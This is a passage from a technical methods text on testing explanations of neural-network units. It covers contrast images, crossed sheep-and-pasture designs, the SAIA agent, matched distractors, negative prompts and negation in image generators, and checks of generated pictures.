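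where $\epsilon$ is the unit's average activation. The image must produce a below-average activation in unit $i$ and activity much like that of the top images in the rest of the layer. FALCON then captions the contrast images and deletes any word that appears in both lists. For the komondor unit this removed "dog" and "white". For another unit, the contrast images showed vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side", since the top images showed ambulances from the side.

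For each of 115 features, Kalibhat and colleagues showed people images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, and asked which of three descriptions fitted only the first group. People chose FALCON's description 86.4 per cent of the time, MILAN's 13.5 per cent and that of Network Dissection, an older method with a fixed vocabulary, 0.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence for FALCON than it seems, because FALCON builds its descriptions to separate those same two groups of images, and nobody tested whether the descriptions predicted activations on new images.

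FALCON did badly on generated images in the CoSy tests by Kopf and colleagues, where its descriptions of units in the hidden layers of ResNet-18 had AUCs of about 0.5. However, FALCON normally describes a unit only if enough images activate it strongly and those images resemble one another. Fewer than 50 units met these conditions, too few for the random samples that Kopf and colleagues wanted, so they set the thresholds for both conditions to zero. The poor scores therefore apply largely to units that FALCON would normally skip. Kalibhat and colleagues, who developed FALCON, estimate that less than 20 per cent of the units they studied can be explained individually.

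Neither experiment shows whether the contrast images helped. That requires comparing descriptions made with and without them, as Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) did in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. For each of a unit's top 30 images, they used CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activated the unit below its average.

They also replaced FALCON's deletion of words, which can remove a word that is partly right. A komondor is a dog, after all. If $p$ is the CLIP vector of a top image and $n$ that of its contrast image, both of length 1, the new method computes

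$$v = p - \gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n$$

This subtracts the part of $p$ that points in the same direction as $n$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes all of it, and $\gamma = 0.5$ removes half. The program averages the results, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more, and picks the text whose CLIP vector fits best.

Several methods labeled one unit "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all its top images contained a spider. With contrast images of spiders and insects without webs, the new method labeled it "spider web". Generated pictures of webs activated the unit strongly, and pictures of spiders did not. The image with the fifth-highest activation, a web with no spider, was already evidence for the "spider web" label.

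Averaged over four models, the AUC against random photographs was 0.87 with contrast images and 0.81 for SemanticLens, which uses the same kind of vectors without them. The average correlation between predicted and real activations on ordinary photographs rose only from 0.233 to 0.242. Contrast images also helped earlier, when a vision-language model was proposing descriptions. Of 600 proposals, 529 were distinct when the model was given both groups of images, compared with 390 when it was given only the top ones.

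Images chosen in this way are useful for suggesting descriptions, but they can't serve as controls in the final test because the program selected them for the unit's weak response. Even if a unit produced random numbers, the top images would all lie above its average and the contrast images all below it, so the AUC would be 1. Selecting near misses because they activate the unit, as in a search for failures, biases the AUC downward. For the final test, the researcher should choose new images by what they show and keep all of them, whatever their activations.

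### The crossed design

Contrast images can also point to the wrong part of a combination. Bouanani and colleagues warn that when a unit responds to a cat in a carton and all the contrast images show cats without cartons, their method may choose "carton". To find out whether the cat matters, the researcher needs an image of a carton without a cat.

A crossed design includes every combination. For the hypothetical sheep unit it has four image sets: sheep in a pasture, sheep without pasture, pasture without sheep, and neither. Call their average activations $m_{SP}$, $m_S$, $m_P$ and $m_0$. The effect of sheep is the average of two comparisons, one with pasture in both images and one without it:

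$$\text{sheep effect} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{SP}-m_P)+(m_S-m_0)\big]$$

The effect of pasture is

$$\text{pasture effect} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{SP}-m_S)+(m_P-m_0)\big]$$

The interaction measures how much the effect of sheep depends on whether there is pasture:

$$\text{interaction} = (m_{SP}-m_P)-(m_S-m_0)$$

These are the results for three hypothetical units:

| | Both | Sheep only | Pasture only | Neither | Sheep effect | Pasture effect | Interaction |
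|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture unit | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Unit that needs both | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Unit that needs either | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −3.4 |

All three units have the same average activation on each of two sets, sheep in a pasture and images with neither feature, so those sets alone can't distinguish them. Adding empty pastures identifies the pasture unit, because its average activation there is 3.7, nearly as high as the 4.0 for sheep in a pasture. But the unit that needs both features would still look like a sheep unit, because its average falls from 4.0 to 0.4 on empty pastures. Only images of sheep without pasture, where its average is 0.5, show that a sheep alone is not enough to activate it strongly.

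The sign of the interaction, unlike the averaged effects, distinguishes a unit that needs both features from one for which either is enough, so it is best to report all four means. The face cells that Arcaro and colleagues studied were closer to the either-or pattern, since a body made a difference only when there was no face.

If the sheep without pasture stand on concrete, the pictures with neither sheep nor pasture should show the same kind of concrete. If they showed typewriters instead, the comparison $m_S - m_0$ would also include any response to concrete.

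Measuring an interaction takes more images than measuring an averaged effect. If each set has $n$ images and the activations within a set have standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt n$ for an averaged effect and $2s/\sqrt n$ for the interaction. With 25 images per set and $s = 1$, the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.4. That is more than precise enough to detect an interaction of 3.4, but an interaction of 0.5 could easily be noise.

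Setting negative values to zero can also create an interaction. The unit in the earlier example adds 3 for a sheep and 1.5 for pasture, subtracts 2, and sets negative results to zero. Its four values are 2.5, 1.0, 0 and 0, which gives an interaction of 1.5. Before negative results are set to zero, the values are 2.5, 1.0, −0.5 and −2, and the interaction is 0. Researchers who can access these earlier values should record both sets.

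The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so sheep, pasture and fence require eight. Crossing the described concept with one suspected feature at a time requires fewer sets, but it misses units that respond only to a combination of suspected features.

### SAIA keeps the object and removes the suspected attribute

SAIA, the self-reflective agent mentioned above, tests class scores rather than hidden units. It is given an object, for example "vase", and has to find out what else raises the score, such as flowers in the vase. Its comparison images therefore keep the object and remove the suspected attribute. For the hypothetical sheep unit, this would mean comparing sheep in pastures with sheep in other places.

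The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first generates and edits images until it has a conclusion. It then checks this conclusion as follows:

1. A separate instance of the language model writes ten prompts for images of the object with the suspected attribute and ten for images of the object without it. Other details vary within each group.
2. An image generator draws the 20 pictures, and the tested model scores them.
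3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the agent stops.
4. Otherwise it looks for another explanation of the scores and starts a new round of experiments.

In one case, the agent had concluded that a classifier recognises teddy bears best in educational settings. Among the 20 pictures, the scores were highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its conclusion. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. A ten-round run costs about three dollars.

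To measure how well this works, the researchers built 130 models that each score images for a known object and attribute. The 18 types of attribute include colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the attribute. For example, one model detects birds but lowers the score if there is no beach. If the detector finds no bird, the score is low and random.

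SAIA's descriptions predicted high and low scores better with each round of checking. They also did better than descriptions based only on top images, descriptions from an agent like MAIA without the self-check, and the best descriptions from ten such agents. The last comparison suggests that the improvement doesn't come just from having more attempts. When GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's about 60 per cent of the time for models with a strong preference, which is a modest advantage.

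SAIA's 20 pictures all contain the object, so they cover only half of a crossed design and can't reveal high scores that occur without the object. The benchmark's bird detector can't make this error, because the researchers built it so that a beach without a bird can't produce a high score. In a real classifier, such a beach might score high, as the bird feeders did.

Ten further models had two preferences each. Five lowered the score unless both attributes were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five gave a high score if either attribute was present, and SAIA identified both in only one. The agent without the self-check never found both. The researchers think that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one sufficient attribute. For example, when the detector preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA settled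 on traditional park benches in natural settings. Five models of each kind are too few for precise rates, but the either-or preferences were harder to find.

SAIA also examined two widely used models. CLIP scores the similarity between a picture and a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8 is an object detector, trained here for driving scenes. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians more confidently when there is a crosswalk. The researchers then repeated the comparisons with real photographs. The table gives average scores with and without the attribute.

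| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but their sizes vary a lot between generated and real images. The teacher result shrinks to 0.02 in real photographs, which is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. The pedestrian result is much larger in real photographs. Other differences between the photographs could explain some of this, since people on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Adding and removing a crosswalk in the same photograph would test this.

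The same procedure could test a hidden unit if the researcher replaced the class score with the unit's activation. But the researcher doesn't know in advance whether a hidden unit responds to the object, so they would also need pictures of the attribute without the object.

### Giving controls the same effort as targets

Targets and controls can differ in how hard the researcher worked on them. If a researcher generates sheep pictures until they look right, crops them well and keeps the best, but takes the first empty fields the generator produces, the targets have an advantage unrelated to sheep.

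Lad and colleagues faced this problem because the neurons they studied respond to features at particular angles, which text-to-image models can't reliably produce. For each picture generated from a description, they tried rotations through the full circle, small shifts, and changes in size of up to 10 per cent, and kept the version with the highest predicted response. Such a search raises the response to almost any picture. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the 95th percentile, the best of 15 would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54 per cent chance of passing it. Versions of one picture are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller, but it can still be large.

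They therefore applied the same search to random photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons in monkey visual area V4 for which each kind of image passed a threshold.

| Threshold among natural images | Images made from the description | Random photographs after the same search |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 99.5% | 33.2% |
| 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |

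By definition, only 10 per cent of ordinary photographs lie above the 90th percentile. After the search, random photographs passed that threshold for 33.2 per cent of the neurons, so comparing the searched target images with unsearched photographs would have exaggerated the difference. At higher thresholds, the search had little effect on the results for random photographs, so the large gap there must come from what the generated images show.

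Researchers should prepare and select matched distractors the same way as the targets. For example, if they rotate, crop or select the pictures of sheep, they should do the same with the pictures of empty fields, using the same number of attempts. If the targets' score comes from the best of 15 pictures, the distractors' score should too.

### Distractors that are too close

A researcher may be able to make any description of a unit fail by choosing distractors similar enough to the targets. For example, a lifelike model sheep in a pasture would probably activate even an excellent sheep unit. If the distractors are so similar to the targets that the two sets are indistinguishable, every unit has an AUC of 0.5.

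Bouanani and colleagues observed this in practice. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting their vectors removed so much of the animal component that the method returned "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it returned "African elephant".

The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, which look much alike. The average similarity between top images and contrast images was 0.96, where 1 means identical. For two vectors with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2} = 0.28$ and removes most of the useful information along with the shared part. Half subtraction leaves about 0.56. Without added descriptions, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.12 with full subtraction, 0.17 with half, and 0.18 for SemanticLens, which subtracts nothing.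 Subtraction helped here only when the method could also choose from descriptions proposed by a language model. With proposals based on the top images alone, half subtraction reached 0.22, compared with 0.16 for SemanticLens. With proposals based on both groups of images, it reached 0.25, the best result.

These failures concern methods for writing descriptions, but a test can go wrong in the same way. One way to guard against this is to settle on the rival descriptions, and what each implies, before looking at any activations. A distractor is then fair only if the description under test and a stated rival imply different activations for it. A sheep picture with a few altered pixels doesn't qualify, because each description implies the same activation as before. The researcher also has to decide in advance whether "sheep" covers the lifelike model of a sheep, because if it does, the picture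 is a target.

Choosing the rival hypotheses in advance also determines what a failure would mean. If the unit responds as strongly to an empty pasture as to a sheep in one, "sheep" is wrong and "pasture" should replace it. If it responds as strongly to goats but not to empty pastures, "sheep" is too narrow, and something like "grazing animal" may be right. A single pass mark for all distractors would not distinguish these two failures.

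The other protection is to use distractors at several levels of similarity and report each level separately. These AUCs for two hypothetical units are invented:

| Control images | Sheep unit | Pasture unit |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriters on desks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Horses in a pasture | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Goats in a pasture | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Lifelike model sheep in a pasture | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A researcher would accept the "sheep" hypothesis for both units if the only distractors were typewriters, and reject it for both if the only distractors were model sheep. The horse images clearly distinguish the two units, and the goat images show roughly how precise the sheep unit is.

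People can rate the similarity, or a program such as CLIP can measure it, although Bouanani and colleagues caution that contrast images inherit the blind spots of the model that selects them. CLIP might rate two pictures as similar mainly because they share a background. The measure should at least not come from the network under test, which is where FALCON gets it. A network that doesn't distinguish sheep from goats would produce nearly the same activity for both, so the researcher would discard the goats as unfairly similar, even though they are the images that reveal the confusion.

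## Prompts that keep co-occurring features out of generated images

To find out whether a unit responds to sheep or to pasture, a researcher needs pictures of sheep without grass and of grass without sheep. Image generators don't readily produce either. They learn from captioned photographs, and sheep in photographs usually stand on grass, so the prompt "a photo of a sheep" tends to produce a sheep in a pasture. The network under test learned from similar photographs, so its supposed sheep unit may really respond to pasture. If it does, the generated sheep pictures won't reveal the error, because they contain pasture too.

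In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on removing objects, using five prompts that produce an object without mentioning it. One was "English breakfast", which is very likely to produce an egg.

A researcher can name the unwanted feature in a separate negative prompt, rule it out in the main prompt, or name something else to take its place. Naming a replacement is usually safest and works with any generator.

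### How a negative prompt works

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps. At each step a network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program removes some of it. With a negative prompt, the network makes two predictions from the same noisy image, $e_{pos}$ under the main prompt and $e_{neg}$ under the negative prompt. The program combines them with the rule that Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, give for the usual implementation:

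$$e = e_{neg} + w\,(e_{pos} - e_{neg})$$

Here $w$ is the guidance weight. If the negative prompt is empty, $e_{neg}$ is the prediction for empty text, and the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make a picture follow its prompt more closely.

At $w = 1$ the $e_{neg}$ terms cancel and leave $e_{pos}$, so the negative prompt has no effect. Above 1, the result goes past $e_{pos}$, away from $e_{neg}$. Some papers define the weight differently. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, write the rule as $(1+w)\,e_{pos} - w\,e_{neg}$, so a weight of 4 in their notation is 5 here.

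Real predictions have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each prediction moves the picture some distance towards "sheep" and some distance towards "grass". In this example, with invented numbers, the prompt "a sheep" gives (1, 0.8), an empty prompt gives (0, 0), and "grass" gives (0, 1).

| Guidance weight | Sheep and grass, empty negative prompt | Sheep and grass, negative prompt "grass" |
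|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 2.0 and 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 and 4.0 | 5.0 and 0.0 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 and 6.0 | 7.5 and −0.5 |

With an empty negative prompt, a higher weight strengthens the grass as much as the sheep, because the prompt "a sheep" leads the generator to produce both. If the negative prompt is "grass", raising the weight weakens the push towards grass, and weights above 5 push the image away from it.

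One weight controls both effects, so a researcher can't suppress the grass harder without also strengthening everything else in the main prompt. High weights also make pictures less varied. *Concept Removal Guidance* describes a version with a separate weight $\lambda$ for the negative prompt, where $e_0$ is the prediction for an empty prompt:

$$e = e_{pos} - \lambda\,(e_{neg} - e_0)$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.8$ gives (1, 0), which removes the grass and leaves the sheep unchanged. The drawback is that the method needs a third prediction at every step. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) applies it to unsafe content, but the arithmetic is the same for grass.

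### When negative prompts take effect, and what else they change

Ban and colleagues studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per image. They looked at attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt is linked to each part of the image. The word "glasses" was linked to a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the main prompt, but not until about the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt, so the negative prompt has nothing to act on until a face begins to appear.

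Once the predictions from the positive and negative prompts contain the object in the same place, subtracting the negative prediction cancels the object. If the predictions align too late, the object is already nearly complete and only its details change.

Applying a negative prompt too early can add the feature it is meant to remove. When Ban and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" for only the first few steps, glasses appeared in some pictures that originally had none. They explain this with two effects. In an image without glasses, pushing away from them causes a compensating shift towards them in the main prediction. Successive predictions are also very similar, so this shift continues after the negative prompt stops. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats the first effect as useful for producing unusual pictures, but in a control set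 it could add the feature the researcher wants to avoid.

Ban and colleagues therefore recommend applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They compared this with applying it at every step, using 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and GPT-4V as the judge. Applying it at every step removed the object in about 63 per cent of cases, and the shorter window did so in about 54 per cent. (The table's caption gives these two the other way round, but the ratio printed beside them fits only this reading.) But GPT-4V judged the shorter window's picture closer to the original about 83 per cent of the time. Even applying the prompt at every step left the object in more than a third of the pictures, so the images need to be checked afterwards.

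A negative prompt can also change things it doesn't name. Koulischer and colleagues paired the prompt "English breakfast" with an unrelated negative prompt, the view of a skyline. The picture changed, including a teacup in one corner, even though there was no skyline to remove.

Their alternative adjusts the weight during generation. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the unwanted content is forming in the picture, the weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, so an irrelevant negative prompt does almost nothing, and the factor rises to 9 at $p = 0.9$. *Concept Removal Guidance* points out that the factor becomes extremely sensitive as $p$ approaches 1. An error that raises the estimate from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the weight 11 times as large. Koulischer and colleagues also ran only a small test on Stable Diffusion and did not use an object detector to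 check whether the unwanted objects were gone.

The main worry for the sheep test is that "grass" and "sheep" overlap in the generator. If the negative prompt "grass" gives (0.3, 1) instead of (0, 1), because some of the grass in the training photographs had sheep on it, then at a weight of 5 the push towards sheep is 3.8 instead of 5.0. The grass disappears, but the sheep may come out smaller or less typical. If that lowers the activation, the researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to the missing grass.

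In an extreme case, Guo and Du used their own removal method to exclude Van Gogh's style from a picture of a starry night, and the town disappeared as well.

### Why "without grass" can add grass

Writing "a sheep without grass" in the main prompt often fails to keep grass out of the image, because many generators handle the word "without" poorly but respond strongly to "grass".

Part of the reason is that models learn to connect text and images from captions, which mostly describe what a picture shows and rarely what it lacks. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and related models in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. They wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences about each object, and CLIP's vectors for the two groups largely overlapped, making "a dog" and "no dog" almost indistinguishable.

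They also gave the models a picture and four descriptions to choose from. On one dataset, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description was affirmative but only 3 per cent when it was negative, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models often chose a sentence that denied something visible in the picture. A model that reacts mainly to the word "dog" would match "this image does not include a dog" to a picture of a dog. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Extra training on negated captions raised CLIP's accuracy on another dataset, but only from 39 to 54 per cent.

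Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to represent its prompts, so it shares CLIP's difficulty with negation. Koulischer and colleagues say that asking it for a gentleman "without a mustache" is almost guaranteed to produce a mustache. Guo and Du write that "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" can produce glasses more often than "a scientist" does. Neither paper gives counts for these examples.

Newer generators still often include things the prompt rules out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six of them on pairs of prompts, one asking for something and one ruling it out. People judged a sample of pictures from two open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and saw the excluded thing in 87.3 per cent of the pictures that should have lacked it. By an automatic measure, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image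 suppressed excluded things better than the open generators, but fewer than 2 per cent of those two generators' pairs counted as clear successes. However, the measure couldn't classify most of the pairs, and it found far fewer successes than people did in the open generators' pictures.

In all three open generators, an opposite such as "dirty" for "clean" worked better than a phrase with "no" or "not". "Bare concrete" is therefore probably a better prompt than "concrete with no grass".

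These pairs don't show whether mentioning an object adds it, because the comparison prompt asks for the object. The right comparison would be a prompt that doesn't mention it. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) also leave that comparison to future work in *NegT2IBench*. They did find that, across eleven generators, prompts such as "a red cup" succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time and prompts such as "a non-red cup" only 31.3 per cent. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a generator that ignored the colour word should avoid red most of the time. The low score suggests that naming a colour tends to produce it, even after "non-". But some of the excluded colours may be the object's usual colour, which would also lower the score.

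### Generators that take only a few steps

Some generators, such as FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, have no ordinary negative prompt. They are "distilled" from slower diffusion models, meaning they learn to reach a similar result in one to eight steps. Distilled models usually run on the main prompt's prediction alone, which corresponds to $w = 1$ in the formula, where the negative prompt cancels out.

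Raising the weight doesn't help. Guo and Du prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape with the negative prompt "lake", using four steps and a weight of 2.8. The lake stayed and the trees became badly oversaturated. With very few steps, the image can even mix the content of both prompts. This fits the findings on timing, since cancellation needs several steps in which both predictions respond to the same emerging object.

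The workarounds act inside the network's attention layers, where each patch of the image collects information from the words of the prompt. NASA, an earlier method, computes this information separately for the positive and negative prompts, then subtracts a fixed fraction of the negative result from the positive one. NAG also moves the result away from the negative prompt, but limits how far, which protects image quality.

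VSF, Guo and Du's method, combines information from the positive and negative prompts at each image patch, but reverses the sign of what comes from the negative one. If the negative prompt is "grass", patches of field get a strong correction and patches of wool get almost none, because wool matches "grass" only weakly.

Guo and Du tested these methods on 200 difficult prompt pairs, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. They used a multimodal language model to assess whether each picture followed the main prompt and whether it left out the excluded element.

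| Generator and method | Main prompt followed | Excluded element absent |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo model, no negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% |
| Turbo model, NAG, tuned for removal | 97.5% | 32.0% |
| Turbo model, NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% |
| Turbo model, VSF, quality setting | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Turbo model, VSF, strong setting | 87.0% | 54.5% |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 97.3% | 19.0% |
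| Qwen-Image, negation in the main prompt | 99.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 70.5% |

Removing grass from under a sheep should be easier than removing the wheels from a bicycle, so the methods will probably do better than these rates on most control images. The comparisons are still useful. For Qwen-Image, a negative prompt worked better than a written negation, though neither worked well. The strong setting of VSF removed the most among the Turbo methods, but more of its pictures failed to follow the main prompt. GPT-4o did much better than the others but still failed on about three pictures in ten.

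Another option is to change the text's representation before generation begins. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) does this and shows examples from FLUX.1-schnell. Guo and Du found that simply reversing the sign of the negative prompt's representation had almost no effect. Researchers can also use the slower, undistilled version of the generator if there is one.

### Naming a replacement

A prompt such as "a sheep on a tiled floor" avoids all of these problems because it doesn't mention grass and it specifies what should be under the sheep instead. With a negative prompt, the researcher doesn't control what the generator puts there.

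Rott Shaham and colleagues gave their agent MAIA a similar rule for its image-editing tool. MAIA should use wording such as "replace ... with ..." instead of "remove ...". One of their examples turns a dog on grass into a lion.

Replacing a co-occurring feature introduces a new confound. Moving a sheep from a pasture to a tiled floor removes the grass, but it also adds tiles, straight lines and probably indoor light. Suppose a unit has a baseline activation of 2, which rises by 3 for a sheep, falls by 2 for a grid of straight lines and doesn't change for pasture. Its activation is 5 for a sheep in a pasture and 2 for a wheelbarrow in a pasture. The table shows the results a crossed design would give with four different replacements.

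| Replacement for pasture | Sheep there | Wheelbarrow there | Sheep effect | Apparent pasture effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled floor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Wooden floor | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sandy beach | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Concrete car park | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The sheep effect is correct in every row because the pictures with and without a sheep share the same floor. The pasture effect is wrong for the tiles, so a researcher who used only tiles would conclude that the unit responds to pasture as well as sheep. With four replacements, the tiles are clearly the source of the odd result, provided that the researcher reports each replacement separately. Averaging the four results would give a pasture effect of 0.5, which is also wrong.

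More pictures of the same floor don't solve this. Suppose the average activation varies between backgrounds with a standard deviation $\tau$, and between pictures of one background with a standard deviation $s$. With $k$ backgrounds and $n$ pictures of each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{kn}}$$

If both standard deviations are 1, 64 pictures of one background give a standard error of 1.01. Spreading the 64 pictures over four backgrounds reduces it to 0.52, and over eight to 0.38.

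The replacements should differ from one another in colour, texture and lighting, and at least some should keep other features of the original scene. For instance, a beach keeps the open sky and daylight, so a unit that responds to sky would stay active. A green carpet is a poor general replacement because it keeps the colour of grass, but it is a good separate test of whether the unit responds to green.

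### A prompt set for the sheep-and-pasture test

The following set covers all four cells of the crossed design. Every prompt has the form "a photo of [subject] [place], [view]", with these options:

- **Pasture places:** "in a green pasture", "on a grassy hillside", "in a meadow", "in a field of short grass"
- **Other places:** "on a tiled floor", "on a wooden floor", "on a sandy beach", "in a concrete car park"
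- **Other subjects:** "a wheelbarrow", "a bicycle", "a garden chair", "a cardboard box"
- **Views:** "seen from the side", "seen from the front"

| Cell | Example with the first option in each list | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep and pasture | "a photo of a sheep in a green pasture, seen from the side" | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Sheep only | "a photo of a sheep on a tiled floor, seen from the side" | 8 | 8 | 64 |
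| Pasture only | "a photo of a wheelbarrow in a green pasture, seen from the side" | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| Neither | "a photo of a wheelbarrow on a tiled floor, seen from the side" | 32 | 2 | 64 |

None of the 80 prompts contains a negation. The pasture-only prompts include a wheelbarrow as the subject because the generator may add grazing animals to "an empty pasture". The wheelbarrow also gives these pictures one main object, like all the others, so a unit that responds to any central object won't look like a sheep detector. A small extra set of empty pastures is still worth making, in case the unit responds to open fields and the wheelbarrow covers too much of the grass.

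All four cells should use the same generator, number of steps and guidance weight. A first batch of about 20 pictures per cell shows whether the prompts work. If grass keeps appearing in the car park, the researcher can add negative prompts. It is better to give every cell one that names what the cell should lack, because even an irrelevant negative prompt alters a picture, and adding one to a single cell would create another difference between the cells. The sheep-only cell would get "grass, pasture" and the pasture-only cell "sheep". The neither cell would get all three words, and the sheep-and-pasture cell "tiles, concrete, wheelbarrow".

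### Checking what the pictures show

Generated pictures may not match their prompts. A manipulation check tests whether they do, without looking at the unit's activations. Alhamoud and colleagues used one when they generated 10,000 pairs of pictures with and without a particular object. They used OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search for anything named in a text, to check that the object appeared in only the intended picture of each pair.

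A vision-language model can do the same job by answering questions about the picture. For the sheep test, the questions would be "Is there a sheep in this picture?" and "Is there grass in this picture?" A picture stays in its cell only if both answers are as intended. Grass covers an area and has no clear outline, so asking a question may work better for grass than using a detector that draws boxes around objects.

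The wording of the questions matters a lot. Elfatairy and colleagues compared several checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 600 generated pictures. The table shows agreement for four of them as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Checker | One positive question per requirement | Negated wording where the prompt had a negation | One question about the whole prompt |
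|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 | 48.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 | 48.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 35.3 |

A checker should therefore answer one question at a time, and the question should be "Is there grass?" rather than "Is the picture free of grass?" *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models and also found that they have significant trouble with negated questions. Elfatairy and colleagues' checker, which combines an object detector with programs that outline objects and estimate depth, scored 72.0 without being asked questions. Individual people scored only 65.6 when compared with the majority of the other two, so some pictures are ambiguous.

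An overall similarity score from CLIP is a poor substitute for a question-answering model when checking whether an image contains the excluded feature. Gautam and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for the feature differed by at most 0.004 on average between images that should have contained it and images that should not, while a question-answering model's answers differed by 0.09 to 0.16.

If a prompt usually produces the unwanted feature, many of the pictures that pass even a good checker will contain it. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of the pictures that contain grass and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of those that don't. If 30 of 100 "sheep only" pictures contain grass, 3 with grass and about 67 without it pass, so about 4 per cent of the accepted pictures contain grass. If 87 of 100 contain grass, about 9 with grass and 12 without it pass, so about 41 per cent of the accepted pictures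 contain grass. When the checker rejects most of the pictures in a cell, the researcher should change the prompt.

Rejecting pictures can also bias the sample. If the checker rejects 5 per cent of the pictures of sheep in pastures and 60 per cent of those in car parks, the remaining car-park pictures may be unusual, perhaps close-ups with hardly any ground. Researchers should report how many pictures they generated and rejected in each cell, and why. They should set the rejection rules before looking at any activations, and they can repeat the analysis with the rejected pictures included to see how much the results depend on the check.

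The checker may also have learned the same associations as the generator and the network under test. Hosseini and colleagues found that the vision-language models they tested recognised objects less reliably outside the objects' usual settings, and that some models reported absent objects when the setting was typical for them. A checker with this weakness would report sheep in some empty pastures and miss some sheep in car parks.

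These errors would favour the description "sheep". The checker would discard the pasture images that look most like places where sheep graze, which are the best distractors for showing that a unit responds to pasture. The remaining images would activate such a unit less, so it would look more specific to sheep than it is.

Choosing a checker from a different model family than the generator and the tested network helps, especially when CLIP is involved, since one CLIP model could supply the generator's text representation, the checker's image representation and the unit itself. A researcher can also crop the picture to the sheep and ask the checker about it, then hide the sheep and ask about the ground. The most direct safeguard is for people to inspect a random sample from every cell, including rejected pictures, and report how often they disagree with the checker.

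Yes-or-no questions reveal only the problems you ask about. Asking for a list of everything visible could also reveal a toy sheep or a sheepdog. MAIA's description tool works without access to the agent's hypotheses, but it is not enough here because it describes only the regions that activate the unit and would leave out grass elsewhere in the picture.

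## Editing one image into a matched pair

Two generated pictures of a sheep, one in a pasture and one in a car park, differ in more than the ground. The sheep may face another way, stand closer to the camera or have darker wool. Averaging evens out such differences but requires many pictures. A matched pair avoids most of these differences. The researcher takes one image, changes only the feature being tested, and compares the unit's activations on the two versions.

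### Comparing within pairs

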